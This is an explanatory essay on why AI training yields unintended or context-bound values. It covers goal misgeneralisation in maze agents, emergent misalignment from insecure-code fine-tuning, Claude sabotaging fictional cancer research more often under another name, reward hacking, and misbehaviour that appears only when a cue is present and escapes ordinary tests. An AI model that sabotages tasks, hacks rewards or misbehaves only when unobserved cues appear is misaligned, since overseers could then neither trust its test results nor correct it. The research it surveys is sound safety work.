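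This concession is important because Turner's case for tolerating gaps relies on the system's reflection, and here he allows that some values may not survive reflection unless they are broad. One commenter on Soares's post suggested treating self-reflection as a context like any other. Trainers could put the system in situations that make it reflect, and reward it when it decides in favour of diamonds. Nobody knows how far a value learned in mazes is active when the system thinks about itself. Another commenter expected reflection to favour the influences most closely connected with planning, such as curiosity or the pursuit of power. Safety habits would then be like an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person plans around without regarding ice cream as a moral good.

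The same discussion turned to human reproduction. Natural selection gave people several desires, including for sex and for their children's safety, rather than a single wish to spread their genes. Contraception has since separated sex from having children. One participant pointed out that birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise. Another answered that a substantial number of people still want children for their own sake, and that these desires have therefore not failed completely. Both are right, so the human case offers little reassurance that a particular value will survive.

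### One goal or many habits

Other critics thought that Turner underrated the effects of reflection. One of them imagined the hard-working boy on a tropical island during a pandemic. He is learning alone from recorded lectures, his grandmother bakes cakes and never scolds him, and he can hear the sea. None of the cues that made him work at school is present. According to this critic, the boy can still make "working hard" an explicit goal, list the likely distractions and plan for them, so that the value no longer depends on those cues.

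A defender of shard theory replied that something must prompt the boy to adopt that goal on the island, and whatever it is must already be active there. The defender and the critic then discussed a man who hates spiders but bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. He never pictures the night in detail, so his dislike doesn't influence him until he wakes with a spider on his nose. The critic thought that an explicit rule to avoid spiders would have made him check for them first. The defender agreed that nothing happens if the man never thinks of spiders, but pointed out that checking only helps if he cares about the answer, and he cares because of the dislike he already has.

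On both accounts, an explicit goal is useful because it brings the relevant facts to mind in situations where no cue does. They disagree about what does the planning. The critic assumes a general planner, separate from the habits, that works out what the habits are for and pursues it directly. The defender thinks planning consists of the habits themselves, with their output fed back in as input. Current language models fit the defender's account in one respect, since the same network writes the plan and takes the next step, with no separate planning module.

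The critic expects the process to go much further. Someone who becomes alert at crunching sounds in a forest at night may realise that they are trying to avoid an ambush. From this and similar cases they conclude that they want to stay alive, then that they want their people to prosper, and so on until one overall goal has absorbed all the habits. A sufficiently intelligent system would complete this process. It would then have a goal to guide it in every situation, but its original values might change along the way. A kind person with separate inclinations to spare lives, cheer people up and be a good friend might combine them into a doctrine and do terrible things in its name.

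The defender guessed that very few kind children actually grow up to do this, because their existing values make them recoil from the doctrine's uglier conclusions. Turner's position is somewhere in between. He expects many systems with situational values to settle into something a utility function can describe, but he regards the function as a measure the system creates for its own trade-offs, such as between diamonds and ice cream.

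Evidence from humans seems to support the defender, though no human has been able to rewrite their own mind. If the critic is right about more capable systems, Foster's gaps are a problem of immature systems, and the danger in mature ones is that a unified goal leaves out something people care about.

A related criticism from psychology is that shard theory neglects top-down control. In 2002, Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman distinguished two systems of attention. The top-down system directs attention according to a person's current goals. The other reacts to striking events and can interrupt the first, as when smoke distracts a student from a lecture. Conditioned habits work largely through this second system. But a person reaching for a carton of juice can remember that it belongs to a colleague, and stop. People also learn much of what they plan for by imitation or by being told, rather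 than through their own rewards.

This control is real but unreliable, as dieting shows. It makes gaps narrower than the simplest version of shard theory implies, but a person may still not remember the right thing in time. The point about being told applies even more to language models, which learn most of their concepts from text before any training with rewards.

### Seeking and refraining

Turner also discussed which values are worth instilling. Even if developers gave an AI a strong and widely active aversion to killing by penalising it whenever it killed someone in training, he thinks the aversion would remain crude, while a wish to protect and help people would grow.

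He reasons that a wish for something, like the baby's for a lollipop, leads to further occasions on which it is rewarded, so it reinforces itself and spreads. An aversion to killing does not lead to further occasions for not killing, so it gets little reinforcement. Meanwhile, the system's other aims may be easier to achieve if it ignores the aversion. Those aims could lead it to choose plans in which the killing is so far in the background that the aversion never activates.

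One commenter thought the real issue was how much the system's choices affect the outcome. The update rule from reinforcement learning bears this out. If every available action in a context *c* brings the same reward *R*, the average update is

α · Σₐ π(a | c) · R · ∇ log π(a | c) = α · R · ∇ Σₐ π(a | c) = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their sum has no gradient. An AI that writes product descriptions can't kill anyone by choosing one adjective over another, and a penalty for killing teaches it nothing there. The same is true of some positive values. A baby that always carries a juice dispenser gets juice whatever it does, and a baby in a desert gets none. Conversely, in a place where it is easy to kill people by accident, an aversion to killing would receive plenty of training. Turner granted that it might then become more sophisticated.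 He still felt that there was an important difference, but said that he couldn't quite articulate it.

Another commenter described a difference that doesn't depend on the amount of training. A prohibition filters plans the system has already produced, whereas a positive aim helps produce them. A model that must never buy a ticket it knows clashes with an appointment has no reason to check for a clash, but a model that aims to make the trip go well does. Positive aims can be too broad, though. A system that aims to protect people might decide to keep them alive but unconscious, so a blunt rule against drugging anyone would be useful.

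Experiments on animals give Turner some support. Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported in 1979 that rats that had learned to fear a signal for electric shock lost the fear when the signal came repeatedly without a shock in a different chamber. The fear returned when the rats went back to the first chamber. Bouton's later work showed that the rats had learned the signal was now safe without unlearning the fear, and that this second lesson depended more on its surroundings than the first. In 2015 Bouton and Scott Schepers found a similar effect with punishment. Rats learned to press a lever for food in one chamber and stopped when presses brought shocks in another. They began pressing again when they returned to the first chamber.

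A learned restraint can thus apply in fewer situations than the tendency it holds back, which is how the aversion to killing that Turner discusses might fail. The comparison with rats has limits. A rat's habit of pressing a lever for food also weakens somewhat when the rat moves to a new chamber, so habits of action depend on their surroundings too. And a language model, unlike a rat, can read an explanation of why it should refrain.

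## Why the same training can teach different values

Unlike Turner's imaginary mother, who could choose what her son would care about, developers can only reward or correct what an AI system does. Most conduct fits more than one value. For example, when an AI gives welcome warnings in a chat, they could come from care for the user or from a wish to please.

The same training can teach different values because of underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this ambiguity precisely for reinforcement learning. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every situation that training covers. An agent trained there may pursue the unintended goal once it meets a situation where the two goals require different actions.

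The reward enters the update rule only as a number, so training for two different goals can be identical. Suppose one developer rewards an agent for reaching a coin, another rewards an agent for reaching the end of the level, and the coin always lies at the end. Both agents receive the same rewards at the same moments. If the developers also use the same starting weights, levels and random draws, they will end up with exactly the same network. When somebody moves the coin, that network's behavior will not match what at least one of the developers wanted. Because the reward does not distinguish between the two goals, the one the network pursues must depend on something else, such as its structure, its random starting weights or what it learned earlier.

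### The coin, the cheese and the yellow line

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, where it had to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

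The reward in CoinRun was correct, so this failure was not goal misspecification, in which developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case of misspecification in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no more accurate.

Even "the right-hand end" may be too vague a description of what the agent had learned. Its training method used one component to choose actions and another, called the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the final wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin in a single training run.

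The substitute doesn't have to match the intended goal perfectly during training. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour substitutes that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that occur more often than the reward.

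A few examples that separate the goals can make a large difference. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The failure was harder to remove in mazes, where an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on that location until the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

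Developers can also use training methods that select informative levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less reward than it could have. A corner-seeking agent has high regret when the cheese is not in the corner, so the methods show it more of those levels. This reduced goal misgeneralisation in some cases, whereas sampling levels at random gave poor results. But the methods can only favour levels that the designers thought to make possible.

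Training can leave a network with more than one of the competing goals. Mini and colleagues studied a network, also trained by Langosco's team, that pursued both the cheese and the corner. In one of its middle layers, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activity laid out like the maze) tracked where the cheese was. By raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values, the researchers could often send the agent to a spot they chose. So the network had a part that served the pursuit of cheese even though the agent often went elsewhere, much as shard theory would predict.

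Chance can also decide what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. To investigate why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the training levels.

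The proposed explanation is that agents learn to find the yellow line in different colour grids. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent that uses the red grid can't see a green line against a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid can see both objects and tends to choose the green line. The first agent seems to care about colour and the second about shape, but the difference comes from an arbitrary choice of grid early in training. The explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line. Also, of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one was highly capable and yet strongly preferred a white gem to a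 yellow line.

### Training in two stages

Language models go through several stages of training, so a value learned in one stage may affect what the model learns in the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. An agent sees a picture and has to reach an object, such as a red cross. It gains 1 point for reaching the object, loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and has at most 200 steps. The objects come in 12 combinations of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

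Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each. They then copied each agent and trained the copies further on a second object, covering every red and black object, which produced 96 more agents. The main analysis covers all 108. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. For these tests they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran 100 episodes for each pair. The agents had not been trained to choose between two objects.

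The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score, as chess federations rate players. They assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, as in the earlier example about stopping and continuing. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, must choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Across all 298 agents in the study, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

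In this limited sense, the agents had something like a utility function over objects. But each result is an average over 100 random mazes, so it would hide the kind of context dependence that Mini and colleagues found, where the distance to the cheese affected which goal the agent pursued.

The scores also show that the agents generally valued shape more than colour, the opposite of the 89 per cent result for the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that when the original game shrank its images for the agent, lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. That may partly explain the difference. In Brown and Young's mazes, the cross was the most influential feature and black, the colour of the walls, was the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and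 cared only weakly about diamonds.

Values from the first stage persisted. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds afterwards, although the second stage never rewarded either. Early values could also hinder new ones. An agent that learned to seek a red diamond and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It already went towards red things and so collected much of the reward, which meant that training did little to teach it about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect a shock after a noise learns little about a light that later accompanies the noise.

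### Predicting values from a training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. The method replaces the 4.8 million weights in an agent's network with ten numbers, written *w*, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

A vector φ describes each object by marking its colour and its shape among the ten possible features. The value of an object is

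v = φ · S w

where *S*, the saliency matrix, is a table that sets how readily the network picks up each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. Faced with a single object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. Faced with two, it divides its choices between the first, the second and neither in proportion to e^v for each object and 1 for neither.

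For a training stage whose goal is the object *g*, the method adjusts *w* in small steps to increase

J = Π(g) + τ · h(Π(g))

Here Π(g) is the probability of reaching the goal, and h is the entropy of that probability, which is largest when the outcome is a coin toss. The entropy term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, since real agents aren't, and τ sets how much this matters. The direction of each step is

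∇J = (1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

As the goal's value approaches 1/τ, the factor (1 − τv) shrinks to zero and learning stops. In the fitted model τ is 0.698, so learning stops at a value of 1.43, where the agent reaches its goal about 81 per cent of the time. This accounts for blocking, because the second stage starts from the *w* that the first one produced, and if that *w* already gives the second goal a high value, there is little left to learn.

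The researchers fitted 57 numbers (*S*, τ and a starting value for *w*) to bring the predictions for all agents as close as possible to the observed choices. The example in the table uses these fitted numbers but assumes, for simplicity, that *w* starts at zero and that each stage runs until learning stops.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
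| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.43 |

The last two agents value a red cross equally, so a test on red crosses could not tell them apart. They differ when offered a blue cross and a red ring, which neither agent saw in training. When they reach one of these objects, the agent trained only on the red cross chooses the blue cross 63 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the agent trained in two stages.

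Brown and Young measured the method's error as the divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, which is zero for perfect predictions. The error was 0.1513, against 0.3679 for random guessing. Any model that adds separate values for colour and shape would have an error of at least 0.1247, so the method achieves almost nine tenths of the improvement over guessing that such a model could make. The method also worked on agents with two stages of training when the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage. Its error was then 0.1851, about half that of guessing.

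Ignoring everything before the last stage of training made the method much worse, with an error of 0.2041. A version that used both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full method, with an error of 0.1534. The order did affect agents whose two goals shared a feature, but most of the variation came from which goals the agents had trained on. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so some of the remaining error may be due to the kind of luck that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

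### Moral values and matters of style

Language models face a similar ambiguity when they learn what somebody wants. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An AI assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or that they want family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which conclusion language models draw.

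The test pairs a moral value with a surface feature. A prompt lists 5, 20 or 40 choices a user made between two AI products. For example, the user might always choose a product that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the styles are swapped, so that the product that avoids harm writes informally and the one that promotes justice writes formally. The values came from lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and crowdworkers helped pick surface features that people regard as shallow.

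The score is the proportion of new choices in which the model follows the value. Each choice has two options, so a model that guessed would score about 0.5. Across nine models and 104,725 trials, the average was 0.30, and every model scored significantly below 0.5. The models had therefore learned something from the examples, but mostly the style, which they followed 70 per cent of the time. A score near 0.5 would have been less informative, since it could come from a model that ignored the examples or one that followed each cue half the time.

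More examples did not help, because they repeated the same ambiguity. The scores were 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30 as the number of examples rose. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the average to 0.25, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them explicitly to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33.

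Following the style is not obviously a mistake, since the user's choices fit a preference for the style as well as they fit a preference for the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that it is not always reasonable to expect models to follow the value. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying because the instructions remove the ambiguity. The models did well when the researchers named the values, so they apparently had trouble working out which value lay behind the choices. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may score differently. They also measured how models predict a user's preferences, not what the models themselves value.

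The test put its examples in the prompt, without changing the models' weights. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect from training. Researchers rewarded a language model for correct answers to questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. Every reward was accurate, but the model learned to choose the position, much like the agent that ran past the coin. Its behaviour also shifted on data outside its training.

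### Why a general rule can win

In all these cases the network learned something cruder than its designers wanted. Training can also produce a value much broader than the examples. Language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, often give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Examples of bad medical advice fit the rule "give bad medical advice" exactly as well as the rule "give harmful answers", but the model often learns something closer to the second.

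Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and two co-authors compared the two outcomes in 2026. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), they argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the task. One plausible reason is that the broad rule needs a smaller change. A pretrained model can already tell harmful answers from helpful ones, so fine-tuning only has to shift it towards the harmful ones. To learn the narrow rule, the model must also limit that shift to medical subjects. If all the examples are medical, training does not reward learning this limit.

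Brown and Young's model gives a rough idea of the arithmetic. Suppose that a general feature and a narrow one are both present in every training example, that neither spills over to the other, and that the network picks them up with strengths s₁ and s₂. Training then gives the general feature a share of the learned value equal to

s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

If the general feature is twice as strong as the narrow one, it gets 80 per cent of the value, and if it is half as strong, it gets 20 per cent. Nobody has shown that language models follow this formula, but it suggests that a network mainly learns the rule it can represent most easily, whether people would call that rule general or narrow.

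Neural networks often do well on new examples although they are large enough to memorise the ones they were trained on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the common explanation that the learning algorithm has a built-in bias towards simple models, and that simple models generalise well. Even if this is true of ordinary performance, what is simple for a network may not be what its designers had in mind. Running right is simpler than looking for a coin, and formality is probably easier to detect than respect for justice. A bias towards simplicity can therefore favour a broad rule in one case and a superficial one in another.

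If training favours the general rule because it requires less change to the weights, a network with more room to change should be better able to learn the narrow one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) supports this for one model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code with a method that limits how many independent directions the weights can change in. As they loosened the limit, the model wrote more insecure code, as it was trained to, while its rate of misaligned answers in ordinary prose fell from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. A smaller version with 14 billion weights did not show this pattern, so the result may not hold generally.

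A value that spreads broadly may still not act everywhere. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful examples and gave them 822 test prompts. They used the original models' internal activity to measure how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that centre tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Examples written as advice, which is closer to the form of the test questions, also led to significantly more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code.

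*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it considerably more brittle than earlier reports implied. The researchers suspect that it partly reflects superficial properties of the datasets. Their experiments did not test whether good values behave the same way. If they do, care learned in chat might well extend beyond chat, but it would probably weaken as situations became less familiar.

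### How far the mazes bear on language models

The argument about the two developers and the coin holds for any network and any reward. If two values earn the same rewards throughout training, the rewards cannot explain why a language model learns one rather than the other. The maze agents' particular preferences don't carry over in this way. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and they expect that the agents' preference for shapes reflects that kind of network.

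Their finding about early values is more suggestive. Some of the habits a model picks up in pretraining may already earn good ratings. If agreeing with people is enough to satisfy the raters, later training may do little to build a separate concern for people's interests, just as the agent that liked red things learned little about crosses. Developers could test this conjecture by checking whether models that start out less agreeable come to care more about people's interests after training on the same ratings.

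Language models differ from the maze agents in two important ways. The agents started from random weights and learned only from pictures and rewards, whereas a language model already has concepts of harm, honesty and politeness, and its developers can tell it in writing which value they mean. On the other hand, the mazes had only ten features, and the researchers knew them all and assumed that their values add up. Nobody has a list of the features that a large language model might attach a value to, and concern for a person's interests may not divide into parts as neatly as a red cross divides into color and shape.

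Results from experiments with prompts may not hold for training. When Li and colleagues put eight harmful examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, harmful answers did not decline with distance from the training data, and in three of the four models they became more common. The Deep Value Benchmark measures what models infer from examples in a prompt, but a value learned through training may generalize quite differently.

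Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train hundreds of agents because each took about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. They point out that repeating such experiments on the largest models would be infeasible. So a developer who trains a large model once and finds that it cares about users in an unfamiliar setting can't easily tell whether a second run on the same data would have had the same result.

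## How a value becomes tied to cues in its surroundings

The agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal. Training can also teach the right goal but leave open when it applies. Suppose that in every example where a model looked after a user's interests, it was chatting with that user. The rule "in a chat, look after the user" fits those examples as well as "look after the user" does. The cue may also be much more arbitrary than a chat, such as the format of a question, the language, the model's name, or a line in the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's first message).

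### A condition that training never tests

A small extension of the earlier scoring formula shows how a behaviour can end up divided between the two rules. Let *b* be the model's inclination towards the behaviour before training. Training can add *u*, which acts in every context, and *k*, which acts only when the cue is present. With *z* equal to 1 when the cue is there and 0 when it isn't,

d = b + u + k·z

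and, as before, the logistic function turns *d* into the probability that the model shows the behaviour.

If every training example contains the cue, *z* is always 1, and the model's behaviour during training depends only on the sum of *u*, the learned change that applies in every context, and *k*, the change that applies only with the cue. Each update raises both by the same amount if the network picks up the cue as readily as it picks up whatever all contexts have in common. Suppose *d*, the log-odds of the behaviour, starts at *b* = −3, where the model shows the behaviour 5 per cent of the time, and training continues until *d* = 3, where it does so 95 per cent of the time. *u* and *k* each rise by 3, so without the cue *d* is 0 and the behaviour appears half the time. If the network picks up the cue twice as strongly, *k* accounts for 80 per cent of the total rise, and the behaviour appears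 only 14 per cent of the time without the cue. A developer whose tests all contain the cue would see 95 per cent in both cases.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the ambiguity doesn't depend on them. Only examples that lack the cue can show the model whether the behaviour should continue without it.

### Cues that nobody planted

Developers build the later stages of training from many separate datasets, each with its own typical wording. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced the effects in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers at the institute Ai2 published all its training data. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in that data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in one set of coding exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with computer code, even when the questions have nothing to do with programming.

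Another case from Murray and colleagues is closer to a value. The developers of Tülu 3 wanted it to disagree with users who are wrong, and about 250 of its training examples rejected false claims about inventions. If a user asked when James Watt invented the airplane, the model was to reply that he didn't. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked in the same format. To check the cause, the researchers trained models on different mixtures of examples. Removing the rejections reduced the false denials. So did adding questions in the same format about things the named person did invent, which meant the format no longer predicted the answer.

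Later training doesn't necessarily break such a tie. Tülu 3 had learned to associate LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, with mathematical software that it could not run, so it made up the software's output. The habit survived reinforcement learning on maths problems, although that training rewarded only correct answers. Models from the largest companies show similar lapses. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's habit to its source, but not this reply.

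The subject of a conversation can also be a cue. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used only maths questions to train a small model to put its final answers in a box. The model then boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also opened with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers, the figure was 94.5 per cent. An opening sentence that said nothing about boxes raised it to 62.5 per cent, which the researchers could not explain. Perhaps the model learned to write the opening sentence whatever the subject, and that sentence then acted as the cue.

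### The name Claude

The most direct evidence that cues affect a commercial model's moral conduct comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional dilemma set in cancer research, where the AI could serve its goal by sabotage. The model misbehaved quite often when the AI in the story was named Claude, and significantly more when it had a randomly chosen name instead.

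Sabotage would affect the research in the same way whatever the model is called, so an aversion to sabotage itself should not depend on the name. The result suggests that part of the model's good conduct belongs to a character called Claude. Even under that name, the model did not behave well enough, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute to the training data. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the examples meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless were ordinary chats without tools. Such data had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for scenarios in which the AI acts on its own.

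Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from training in other skills, or safety training might have left gaps. They think the gaps were the main cause. They hypothesise that in a situation safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it learned to expect from its original training text. It would then treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continue as an AI in such a story would, and in much science fiction AIs behave badly. In terms of the formula, a missing cue removes *k* and leaves the model with *b*, which may not be neutral.

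Two other results support the hypothesis. Further reinforcement learning made misbehaviour less common in experimental models, even in one that had received no special preparation, so reinforcement learning was probably not the source of the misbehaviour. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the model's training text, without changing the later training, also reduced it. Neither result rules out the simpler possibility that an unfamiliar name makes a scenario look more like fiction, where the model plays a part it would not play as itself. That would be compatible with the hypothesis, but the worry would be narrower, because the prior might matter mainly in contexts that look like stories.

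Kutasov and colleagues also asked open-ended questions about values to models they had trained on documents about Claude's constitution. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference remained when later training included high-quality replies in line with the constitution, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character.

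A question about Claude may be partly a question of fact, which a model can answer from documents as an employee can recite the company's code of conduct. That makes the gap between its answers about "Claude" and about "you" more worrying, because if the documents had shaped the model's own values, questions using the word "you" should have produced the same answers.

It has become common to think of a model as a character. In February 2026 Anthropic published an essay on the view that Claude is something like a character in an AI-generated story. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the influential idea that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training selects one, the assistant. Reflection, which develops Beam, treats a stable identity as a safety requirement. It seeded that identity with examples, half with Beam's own system prompt and half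 with a generic one. Mixing the prompts should discourage the model from tying its identity to either one.

What a model learns about its character can also generalize too broadly. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples taught the model that Ai2 had made it, but Murray and colleagues report that it then sometimes claimed Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

### Confining bad behaviour to a cue

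Training can also tie bad conduct to a cue, and researchers have tried to use this to make models safer. The work began in 2025 with the discovery of emergent misalignment, when Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks where the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of open questions, and to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled the coding tasks. So the behaviour was general but also tied to a cue, as it would be if both *u* and *k* had grown.

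Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the amount of misalignment also varied between test questions. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

Betley's team had also trained models on the same insecure code, but with users in the examples asking for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They begin each training example with a line asking for the unwanted trait, and they leave the line out when they test the model.

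In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with a line saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model almost never used Spanish without that line, but it still often wrote in capitals. A name can have the same effect. The researchers first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish, then trained it further on Spanish answers in capitals. Telling the model during this training that it was Bob reduced its later use of Spanish without the cue about as well as mentioning Spanish did. The name Alice, which they had linked to capitals, had a weaker effect.

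For the insecure code, Tan and colleagues used a line that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. A similarly worded line that mentioned code but no flaw in it didn't help. They suggest that the right line makes the behaviour less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on its general tendencies to change.

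The formula gives the same result. Suppose the line already raises the score by 4 before training. Training then starts at d = 1 instead of −3, and d has to rise by only 2 to reach the same point. The model's general tendency *u* therefore grows by 1 instead of 3, and without the line the model shows the behaviour 12 per cent of the time instead of 50. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses a trait better when the examples share a few lines than when they use many different ones. This also fits, because a behaviour can attach more easily to a more constant cue.

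Anthropic uses the method in practice. Monte MacDiarmid and others reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in a version of the company's reinforcement learning. The original bad behaviour in that case was reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic also used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6.

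### What ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether three common treatments for emergent misalignment remove it or tie it to a cue: inoculation, mixing the harmful examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. They tested each model on ordinary questions, then on the same questions with something that recalled the harmful training data, such as an instruction to lay out the answer like code. They call misalignment that is tied to a cue conditional misalignment.

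| Fine-tuning | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts (%) | Misaligned answers, prompts with the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20 | 65 |
| Insecure code (20%) mixed with good chat (80%) | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

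In the case shown in the second row, a developer who relied on the usual questions would have concluded that the problem was solved. The good examples, which lack the cue, reduce the model's general tendency to misbehave, while the harmful ones strengthen its response to the cue, so it learns to misbehave when the cue is present. In another experiment, the good and harmful examples were much more alike. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When three of those questions were reworded to involve fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers 1.4, 4.3 and 8.7 per cent of the time.

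In the third row, ten thousand good examples left very little misalignment even with the cue, and what remained came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o, unlike GPT-4.1, showed almost none of the effect after training on the code that users had requested.

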